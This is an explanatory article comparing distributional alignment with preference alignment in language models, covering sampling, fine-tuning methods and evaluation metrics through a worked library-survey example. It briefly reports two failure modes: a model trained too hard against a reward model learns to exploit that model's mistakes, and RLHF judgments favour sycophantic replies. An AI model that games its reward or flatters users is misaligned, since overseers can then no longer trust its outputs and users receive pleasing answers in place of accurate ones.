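# Distributional alignment and preference alignment: what supervised, constrained and preference-based fine-tuning preserve

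## What is the difference between matching a population and matching its preferences?

Distributional alignment and preference alignment are two standards for judging a language model's answers, and the same model can do well by one and badly by the other. Distributional alignment is how closely the frequencies of a model's answers match those of a named population. Preference alignment is how closely a model's answers match the ones that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. Developers pursue both through fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text.

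Suppose a town asks its residents how often the public library should open on Sundays. Of those who reply, 60% say "every Sunday", 30% say "some Sundays" and 10% say "never". Someone then asks two language models the same question a thousand times each. The first gives the three answers about 600, 300 and 100 times, which matches the town. The second answers "every Sunday" every time, which is the town's most popular answer and the one most residents would pick if they had to choose one reply for everybody.

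A researcher who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey, or to fill a simulated town with plausible residents, needs a model that matches the population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of this kind. It also names customer support as a setting where matching a population may be the wrong aim, since two customers with the same complaint should hear the same policy.

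The second model also predicts individuals better. If nothing else is known about a resident, "every Sunday" is right 60% of the time, while guessing each answer in proportion to its share is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The same is true in real surveys. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models predict 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from short descriptions of the respondents. GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time. Always giving each question's most common answer, which ignores the descriptions and produces no variation between respondents, was right 52.6% of the time.

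Even a change of prompt can improve one of the two kinds of score while worsening the other. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. On confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. The other two models did not show this pattern. The gain in agreement was small, and Claude's squared errors rose slightly, so the result is better evidence that the scores can move in opposite directions than that improving one requires worsening the other.

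### How a model's probabilities become answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every possible response has a probability, however small. When the response to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probabilities of the letters are the model's answer distribution.

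Sampling means drawing a word at random according to these probabilities. Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, nothing changes. A model that matches the library shares exactly will give the three answers 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely word each time, which is known as greedy decoding.

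The two library models could therefore be one model at two settings. It reproduces the town's distribution of answers when sampled at temperature 1 and always outputs "every Sunday" when decoded greedily. But if training has put all the probability on "every Sunday", changing the temperature cannot bring the other answers back. An observer who sees only greedy answers cannot tell whether the model has lost the other answers.

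A model can also describe a distribution that its own answers do not follow. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option, and compared these percentages with the models' own probabilities for the options. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of World Values Survey questions. So a model may correctly report that the town splits 60/30/10 and still answer "every Sunday" nearly every time when it plays a resident.

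### What each kind of fine-tuning learns from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of each example answer. The most familiar version is instruction tuning, where the data are questions and commands, each with an appropriate response (Jurafsky and Martin). The number of answers per question matters a lot. An SFT data set might contain the library question once, with "every Sunday" as the approved reply, or it might contain the replies of a thousand residents in their actual proportions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses a single target answer per question. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection built from more than 40 sources in which answers naturally vary. Much of that collection shows how particular people answered a series of questions.

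Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers, usually both written by a language model, and marks the better one. Collecting many good comparisons is slow and expensive, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places instruction tuning before either method.

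Comparisons do not record what share of a population holds each view. Suppose the library's residents judge each pair by their own opinion, and those at either end of the scale rank "some Sundays" second. "Every Sunday" then beats "some Sundays" by 60 to 40, and "some Sundays" beats "never" by 90 to 10. Neither result gives the proportion of the town that holds any view. Inferring those proportions from comparisons requires an assumption about how people judge. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that there is an ideal answer distribution and that the more probable of two answers wins in proportion to its probability. In the simplest version, shares of 60/30/10 would produce wins of 67 to 33 and 75 to 25. The residents' votes do not fit this pattern, so a model trained on this assumption would recover somewhat different shares from them.

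Constrained fine-tuning can refer to training under either of two different limits. The more common one restricts how far the model can move from the reference model, which is the model that training starts from. According to *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024), the reference model is normally a pre-trained model after SFT on good demonstrations, and the limit is needed because a model trained too hard on a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Distance is usually measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a weight β sets how heavily training penalizes it. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. From the model that always says "every Sunday" to the town's shares, it is about 0.51; in the other direction it is infinite, because the model gives no probability to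 answers that 40% of residents gave. This limit needs no extra human data, since the comparison uses the reference model's probabilities.

The other limit is on the share of each kind of answer. The developer specifies a target distribution, which is how often the model should give each kind of answer, and needs a way to sort responses into kinds. Dierking and colleagues propose a method in which a second language model labels the perspective each response takes, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix of perspectives near the target. The target can come from a survey, or the developer can choose it, for example by giving each of three perspectives a third.

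The difference matters whenever the reference model's answers don't match the population's. If the reference model answers the library question 85/10/5, a tight limit of the first kind keeps the fine-tuned model near that split, while a limit on shares can move it to 60/30/10. Dierking and colleagues use both at once, so readers can infer very little about what a method preserves from the label "constrained" alone.

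### Answers people give, answers they like, answers a developer wants

Matching a population and matching its preferences are easy to confuse, partly because developers can train a model to do either and call the result alignment. Predicting one resident's answer is a different task from reproducing the share of a town that gives each answer, but both concern what people would say for themselves, which is what a survey collects.

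People may prefer to receive answers that differ from the ones they would give. A resident who would tick "never" may still prefer a reply that sets out the cost of Sunday staff and the likely number of visitors to the single word "never". Another may prefer whatever reply agrees with their existing view. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Ziaei, showed that the human judgments used in RLHF favour sycophantic replies. The annotators may also differ from the population. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) point out in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that preference data reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds, and that annotators from rich Western countries will produce a reward that favours their assumptions.

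The developer may also have its own aims for the model's answers. A town council that puts a chatbot on the library's website might want it to take no side, even though no resident gave that answer in the survey and some would find it irritating. Or the council might want a default answer that changes when a user supplies more information. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such choices can be sensible, but neither a survey nor a set of comparisons can show that they are right.

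A model can sometimes match both a population and its preferences. If 98% of the town had said "every Sunday", a model that nearly always said so would match the population and probably please it too. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a concentrated distribution is appropriate where people strongly agree. A narrow set of answers is a fault only when the answers it should match are more varied.

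### Where the idea came from

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave the distributional standard its present form in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They noted that many people shape a model, including the internet users who write its training text, the crowdworkers who give feedback, and the designers. Because subjective questions have no correct answer to score against, they compared models' answers with opinion polls. Their data set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answer shares of the US public and of 60 groups within it. For each of nine models, they measured how far the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters were from the human answer shares. On ordered scales, the error was smaller when the model's answers were closer to the human ones.

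All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any of the models was. Training on human feedback often made the match worse. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.79 against the answers of political moderates, and its later feedback-trained model text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group improved the match only modestly.

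These are old models, and the questions were American and multiple-choice, so we can infer little about current systems from the results. But the method is still used, and Czolgowski and Iyasele describe its score as the standard metric in the field. Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimising for the score, since a model that matched some groups perfectly would also reproduce those groups' racist views.

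A year later the *Roadmap* gave the idea a name and two neighbours. Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values:

- Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion: the model presents all the reasonable answers, for instance in one reply that explains the case for opening the library every Sunday, sometimes and never.
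- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a parent who works on Saturdays.
- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is, so 60/30/10.

Distributional pluralism is the same as distributional alignment. Preference alignment is none of the three forms of pluralism, although it could produce Overton pluralism if users like balanced replies. Sorensen and colleagues doubted that this would happen reliably, because people also tend to like assertive replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) later trains for Overton pluralism directly, applying RLHF to a single small model so that its reply covers several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism,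 with an individual user in place of a group.

Each form has a different weakness. An Overton reply can suggest an even split by giving the 10% view as much room as the 60% view. A distributional model will voice a harmful opinion as often as the population does. A model can also give varied answers without matching how common each one is in the population. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al.) distinguishes covering the valid answers from matching their frequencies, and a model that gave each library answer a third of the time would do only the first.

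The *Roadmap* also hypothesized that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, an idea that has driven much of the research since. Its reasoning was that ordinary text prediction rewards a model for producing answers as often as people write them, while alignment training does not. In the paper's tests, nearly all the models were further from human survey answers after alignment training than before. Its authors knew of no training procedure at the time that explicitly aimed to match a distribution, and they suggested training on more data from the population concerned.

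Whether a model matches a population depends on which population is meant. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the combined rate of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Similarly, a model could match the library's 60/30/10 split while swapping the views of parents and pensioners.

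## How is each kind of match measured?

Comparing a model with the library survey requires the town's answer shares, the model's answer shares and a measure of the gap between them. Researchers use several measures, which don't always rank models in the same order. Suppose three models differ from the town's 60/30/10 split. One answers 98/2/0, one reverses the town's shares to 10/30/60, and one gives each answer a third of the time.

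### Distances between two sets of shares

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each answer. For the 98/2/0 model, the differences are 0.38, 0.28 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.38. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) describes it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers, which here is 38 residents in every hundred. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) defines distributional alignment as this distance averaged over questions and groups, so lower values are better.

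Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If ten residents in a hundred switched from "every Sunday" to either "some Sundays" or "never", the distance would be 0.1. Wasserstein-1 distance multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it moves, so it is 0.1 for the first switch and 0.2 for the second. A quicker way to calculate it is to add up the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The town's running totals are 0.60 and 0.90, and the 98/2/0 model's are 0.98 and 1.00, so the gaps are 0.38 and 0.10 and the distance is 0.48.

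The distance can be larger on scales with more answers, so researchers often divide it by the number of answers minus one. Santurkar and colleagues introduced a score that subtracts the result from one and averages over questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele prefer this family of measures because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as smaller than a shift to "strongly disagree". The score can look high even when the match is poor. The reversed model gets 0.5 and the 98/2/0 model gets 0.76, so a model that scores in the 0.7s can have lost nearly all of the minority answers.

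Wasserstein-1 also treats every step between adjacent answers as equal, which may not match what residents mean. When the answers have no order, such as which branch library someone uses, there are no steps to count, so total variation is the natural choice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein-1 for ordered questions and total variation for the rest.

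For each answer, KL divergence divides the first distribution's share by the second's, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies it by the first share. The divergence is the sum of the results: KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). From the town to the 98/2/0 model it is infinite, because the term for "never" divides 0.1 by zero. From the model to the town it is finite, at 0.43, because an answer with zero share in the model adds nothing to the sum.

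An infinite score is defensible if the model really cannot produce an answer that a tenth of the town gave. But if the researcher estimated the model's shares from thirty draws, a zero may be due to chance. Researchers commonly replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on the number they choose. The "never" term is 0.46 with 0.001 and 1.15 with 0.000001.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids dividing by zero by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, here 79/16/5, and taking the mean of the two KL divergences (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*). Every answer that either side gives has a nonzero share in the average. The result is the same in both directions and cannot exceed about 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. It suits unordered answers. *Beyond Averages* (Moon,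 Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for which brand of noodles shoppers choose, and Wasserstein-1 for how many packets they buy.

Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so it can make a poor match look respectable. The 98/2/0 model's divergence is 0.13, which someone could report as 87% similarity. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) scored simulated survey answers for similarity using both Jensen–Shannon and chi-square, and the Jensen–Shannon similarity was consistently higher. Chi-square divides each squared error by the share of people who gave that answer, so errors on rare answers count for more.

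| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | KL, town to model | Jensen–Shannon | Dispersion ratio | Agreement with a random resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46% |
| 98/2/0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | infinite | 0.13 | 0.21 | 59% |
| 33/33/33 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 33% |
| 10/30/60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 21% |

The even split is clearly closer to the town than 98/2/0 under total variation, but slightly further away under Wasserstein-1, because it puts so many extra residents at "never", the far end of the scale. A developer could therefore honestly call either model better, depending on the metric.

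### Spread

The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. If the library answers are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the town's standard deviation is 0.67 and the 98/2/0 model's is 0.14, which gives a ratio of 0.21. Ziaei uses this ratio. Huang and Lee use the ratio of variances, which is its square, so the same model would score 0.04. Neither ratio is meaningful for unordered answers, since a standard deviation can only be calculated from numbers.

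A variance ratio of 1 means only that the spread is right. The reversed model has a perfect ratio, yet it is the worst of the three by every distance in the table except KL, which is infinite for the 98/2/0 model. Real results can show the same problem. On Huang and Lee's five-point question about vaccine safety, Gemini 3 Flash had a variance ratio of 0.91, but 63% of its predictions fell in one category and only 1% were neutral, compared with a quarter of respondents. An ordinary statistical model with the same information about each person had a worse variance ratio (0.71) but a better Wasserstein-1 distance (0.16, against Gemini's 0.38). The ratio is useful for diagnosing how predictions differ from the real distribution, but it should be reported with a distance.

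### Why accuracy favours the wrong model

A model that exactly matches the town's distribution of answers agrees with a random resident only 46% of the time, while one that always answers "every Sunday" agrees 60% of the time. The 98/2/0 model agrees 59% of the time (0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.3), so it gains 13 points of accuracy over the matching model by almost never giving the less common answers. No distribution of answers can score above 60%, because "every Sunday" is the answer most likely to match a random resident's.

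Knowing more about each resident raises these figures but doesn't remove the problem, because the best single guess about a 40-year-old parent is still whatever most 40-year-old parents say. In Ziaei's data, giving each country's most common answer to each question was right 63.2% of the time, even though it produced no spread within a country. None of the 16 models in the study did as well, although the comparison favors this rule because Ziaei computed it from the same answers it was scored on. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found something similar with averages. Predicting the average of the other participants' answers for each person beat language models that had a description of the person, in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. Ma and colleagues point out that the same problem affects training, since a reward for exact matches encourages a model to concentrate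 on the most frequent human response.

Weighted kappa, the chance-corrected agreement statistic that Huang and Lee use, compares the squared errors with those expected from the means and spreads of the two sets of answers. It can therefore rise because the predictions have become more spread out, even if they are no closer to the truth. Kappa rose in 23 of Huang and Lee's 24 comparisons between prompts, and in 8 of those the squared error also rose.

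Accuracy is still the right test for someone who only wants to predict individuals. Someone who also wants to match the shares can use scores based on the model's probabilities instead of one drawn answer. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcome, counting the resident's actual answer as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. A model with the town's own shares averages 0.54, the lowest average any set of shares can get, and the 98/2/0 model averages 0.77.

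### Scores for what people prefer

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers a model's response to an opponent's. A tie usually counts as half a win. A reward-model score is the average number that a reward model assigns to the model's responses. Pairwise accuracy tests the reward model itself. It is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the response that someone has already marked as better. Guessing gets 50% on *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test of this kind. In most of its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%.

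Win rates and reward scores assess responses one at a time, so they don't penalize a model for giving everyone its best response. Suppose a judge ranks the library answers by popularity and repeatedly compares one answer from the 98/2/0 model with one from the perfect match. The 98/2/0 model wins 69% of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared fine-tuned versions of the open model Olmo 3 with the base model on story writing. The fine-tuned versions won more than 97% of the comparisons, but the variety among their stories fell by 63%.

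These scores also hide disagreement among judges. In the town, "every Sunday" beats "some Sundays" by 60 to 40. This could mean that 60% of residents firmly want every Sunday, or that every resident is torn and would choose it six times in ten. The standard reward model, Bradley-Terry, assumes that a response's chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores, and it fits a difference of 0.41 in both cases. Pairwise accuracy loses more information, because the benchmark has to mark one response as better and the disagreement of the other 40% counts as part of the error.

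*RewardBench 2* partly accounts for questions with several good answers through its "Ties" questions. A reward model does well on these if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one, and if the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the gaps among the valid ones. This helps protect variety by penalising reward models that arbitrarily favour some valid answers over others. It doesn't test whether a model gives each valid answer at the right frequency, as matching a population requires.

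Judges have biases unrelated to quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required four language models to choose one summary from each of 1,200 pairs, shown in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same position both times on 53% of pairs, so swapping the order reversed its verdict. The most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, did so on 24%. Running both orders and averaging cancels a fixed preference for one position, but it turns many verdicts into ties. It doesn't correct the preference for longer responses that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes, or a judge's preference for its own writing, which is that paper's main subject.

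### Getting a distribution out of a model

All of the distances above require knowing the model's shares. Meister and colleagues compare the three common ways to obtain them.

- Token probabilities: label the options A, B and C, and read the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next word. This takes one pass and involves no sampling error, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could not get them for GPT-5.5 or for Anthropic's models.
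- Repeated sampling: collect many answers and count them. The researcher can ask the question afresh each time or, as Meister and colleagues did, ask for a string of 30 answers in one response. In a string, each answer can depend on the ones before it, so the two versions need not agree.
- Stated percentages: ask the model what share of the population would choose each option. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answers.

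In Meister and colleagues' tests, the percentages a model stated came closest to the human shares, although its own answers need not follow them. The choice of method can even determine whether a model's distribution looks too narrow or too wide, so a claim about that distribution is incomplete without the method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes token probabilities as usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, using the 1,000 imaginary respondents, found that their simulated groups were more divided than the real ones. The distributions were more peaked when they used token probabilities or simulated one person at a time.

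In simulated surveys, researchers often describe a different person in each prompt and pool the answers. Ziaei did this with greedy decoding, so any spread in the results comes from differences between the descriptions. A model's answers could split 60/30/10 across a simulated town even if it always gave the same answer for each resident, and repeating one prompt would not reveal that split.

### How small a gap means anything

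The human shares are estimates too. If a hundred residents answered the library survey, their shares would differ somewhat from the whole town's, and a model that knew the whole town's shares exactly would still show an error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for the expected total variation distance in this situation, with n respondents:

½ × √(2/(πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

For shares of 60/30/10, this is about 0.11 with 20 respondents, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000. More answer options and more even shares raise it. With four equally popular options, a perfect model has an expected score of 0.15 against 20 people and 0.07 against 100. The same formula applies to sampling from the model. Meister and colleagues put the average error from drawing only 30 answers at 0.115, even when the draws come from the true human distribution.

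Researchers can check the noise floor without a formula by splitting the respondents into two random halves and measuring the distance between them. Both halves come from the same population, so any distance is sampling noise. This distance is about twice the noise floor for the full sample, because each half has fewer respondents and both halves are noisy.

Ignoring sampling error can produce false findings. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw results, models seemed to do worst on unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, where the error was 0.277. But the survey contained few such people, and 0.099 of that error was expected from sampling alone. After the correction, unusual groups were no harder to simulate than typical ones. A simple precaution is to estimate the human distribution from as many people as possible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) took human shares from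 the full survey and ran models on a much smaller sample of respondents.

Noise also distorts measures of spread between groups. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares how much average answers vary across societies in surveys and in models. Sampling error in the surveys makes the societies look more different than they are, which makes the model look too uniform by comparison. To correct for this, the paper splits each society's respondents into two halves and keeps only the variation that the halves share.

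The ceiling depends on what the researcher wants to predict. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents in half 1,000 times and ranked the questions in each half by various quantities. For the average answer, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98. For the gap between ideological groups, they correlated at only 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. A model can correlate with one half more strongly than the other half does because its predictions carry no sampling noise.

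A distance also needs to be compared with the score of a crude guess. Moon and colleagues asked models whether shoppers would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions. Four of the models said yes every time and had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.025, because about 95% of the real shoppers also said yes. Predicting the overall human rate of yes answers for every promotion scored 0.001. On brand choice, predicting only each promotion's most popular brand scored 0.216. This was much worse than the 0.074 from predicting the overall brand shares for every promotion, which ignored differences between promotions but included the less popular brands.

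### Matching the total while missing the groups

Suppose half the town are parents, who split 80/15/5, and half are pensioners, who split 40/45/15, so the town as a whole splits 60/30/10. A model that answers 60/30/10 whichever group it is asked to simulate has a total variation distance of zero from the town's distribution and 0.2 from each group's. A council could not use this model to find out which residents would like Sunday opening.

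Averaging the distance over groups helps less than it seems to, because groups defined by a single trait often answer much like everyone else. Ma and colleagues tested a predictor that gave every American respondent the same overall shares for each question. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence across groups was 0.0071, against 0.169 for the language model Qwen3-4B before any further training. They therefore added a second measure, distinctive profile correlation, which correlates the model's departures from the overall shares for each group with the real departures. The predictor scored about zero and Qwen3-4B scored 0.218. This measure captures the direction of group differences but not their size, so a model that tripled every real difference would still score 1.

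A model can also be right about parents and about women but wrong about mothers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave models two traits at once and compared the resulting errors with those for each trait alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, one trait by itself explained the errors better than the two added together, as if the model had dropped the other. These percentages overstate the effect, because noise alone produces some such cases. Using artificial data, they found that the figure would be about 40% if a model combined traits perfectly and 84% if it always dropped one. The models were much closer to 84%.

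A model can also match the answers to each question but miss the links between them. If 60% of the town wants the library open every Sunday and the same 60% would accept a higher library tax, a model that gets both figures right but answers the questions independently will have only 36% of its residents supporting both. The marginal distributions (the answers to each question taken alone) match perfectly, but the joint distribution (how often each combination of answers occurs) is off by a total variation distance of 0.48.

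Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of failure with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, conservatives and women. They had a small model, Phi-3, answer as each group, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using OpinionGPT, a set of add-ons to the model that its developers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answer shares than the prompt did for eight of the ten groups.

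They then took each pair of questions and checked whether groups with a higher average answer to one also had a higher average answer to the other. The pattern of these links in OpinionGPT's answers correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for prompting. The patterns from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.999, so sampling noise in the survey cannot explain these low correlations. However, OpinionGPT's links were slightly closer to the human ones in size, so whether prompting does better depends on the measure.

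This is good evidence that matching the answers to each question separately does not ensure that the correlations between questions match. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the correlations were calculated across the averages of ten overlapping groups. The models also answered every question in isolation, so there were no simulated people whose answers could be consistent with each other. Testing that consistency would require a model to answer the whole questionnaire as one respondent, with access to its earlier answers.

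### Open-ended text

Stories and essays have no fixed options to count, so researchers turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding-based diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is 0 when the responses are all identical.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The software puts the similarity between every pair of responses in a table, divides each entry by the number of responses, and finds the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16.

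Neither number measures a match to a population. If the three library answers were texts with nothing in common, a model that matched the town would have a Vendi score of 2.45, but so would the reversed model. The 98/2/0 model would score 1.10, and the even split would get the top score of 3. To find out whether varied responses match a population, a researcher has to sort them into kinds and compare the shares with human ones, using total variation again.

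Diversity scores depend on which differences the embedding captures. Two essays that take opposite sides on Sunday opening in similar words can have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a model that detects contradictions between responses. In one family of fine-tuned models, responses to contested questions still contradicted each other although their embeddings had converged. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence. Mistakes also add diversity, so on tasks with checkable answers they measured it again among only the correct responses. On one set of programming problems, reduced diversity among correct programs accounted for only 38% of the total loss.

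## What does supervised fine-tuning preserve?

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's answers toward the frequencies in its training data. Those frequencies match the population's only if the data are a representative sample of that population, and much fine-tuning data is not. Even with a representative sample, a model can fail to match the population's frequencies if it trains on too few answers or on the same ones for too long.

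### Why the loss is lowest at the data's own shares

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For one example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the example's answer. If the model gives "never" a probability of 0.1 and a resident answers "never", the loss is 2.30 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The average over all examples is the cross-entropy. If a share pᵢ of residents gave answer i and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

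−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the residents' answers are. Training cannot change it, because it doesn't depend on the model. The second is KL(p‖q), the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when the model's shares equal the data's and positive otherwise. Training can therefore reduce the cross-entropy only by reducing this divergence. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for many prompts, where the loss is a constant plus the average divergence per prompt.

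The entropy of the library data is 0.90 nats, which is the lowest loss any model can have. Only a model that answers 60/30/10 reaches it. An even split has a loss of 1.10, and a model that answers 85/10/5 has a loss of 1.09. The 98/2/0 model has an infinite loss because the KL divergence from the town to it is infinite.

The individual updates also move the model toward the shares in the data. Each example raises the score of its own answer and lowers the scores of the others. Over the whole data set, the net change in an answer's score is proportional to its share in the data minus the model's probability for it. When the model's probabilities are 85/10/5, this difference is −0.25 for "every Sunday", +0.20 for "some Sundays" and +0.05 for "never". It is zero for all three answers only when the model's probabilities match the data, at 60/30/10.

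If a developer cleans the data by replacing every reply with the town's most popular answer, the loss is lowest at 100/0/0, where it is zero. The training method hasn't changed and the final loss is below 0.90, but the model no longer gives the answers that 40% of the town chose.

### Whose answers the data contain

Instruction-tuning data often contain one good reply per prompt, written by a person or another model. A model trained on these replies learns to answer as their writer does. Huang and colleagues show that when the writer is another model, called the teacher, the training target is the teacher's own distribution. If the teacher's answers to the library question split 98/2/0, the student's will tend toward the same split, and collecting more of the teacher's answers will only bring the student closer to it.

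This helps explain why SFT has a mixed reputation for preserving variety. In Ziaei's tests, general instruction tuning roughly halved the spread of one model's survey answers. In open-ended writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that some model families lose more variety during SFT than during DPO. Neither result shows how SFT on a representative sample of human answers would affect variety.

Survey replies are a better source, but they also overrepresent some groups, because some people are more likely to reply than others. If pensioners are twice as likely as parents to return the library questionnaire, the raw replies will overstate pensioners' views, and so will a model trained on them. Pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to people from groups that reply less often. A developer can use the same weights to calculate the training shares.

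### One answer at a time or all the shares at once

A developer with survey data can train on single labels, where each example has one respondent's answer, or on soft labels, where each example has the share of respondents who gave each answer, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-entropy loss uses these shares directly as the target. Single labels drawn from the same respondents give the same target on average, with some sampling noise.

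Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested several kinds of label. Their data set, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center polls and the share of each of 22 American groups that chose each answer. They trained Llama-2-7B on it and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answer distributions and those of humans on two sets of questions that were not in the training data. One was OpinionQA, which also comes from Pew, and the other came from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

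| Labels used in training | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 single answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 single answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On OpinionQA, training on the most common answer achieved less than a sixth of the improvement that training on full shares did. Full shares and 100 single answers differed very little. Suh and colleagues attribute this difference to more than rounding, but the rounding error they give for 100 copies (0.005 per answer) is larger than the difference in either column. The clearer advantage of full shares is that one training example replaces 100.

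Training on individual answers preserves information that is lost when they are combined into the percentage of each group that gave each answer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained on individual answers from SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. Each prompt describes one participant's age, income, education and other traits together, whereas a table of percentages by group usually covers one trait at a time.

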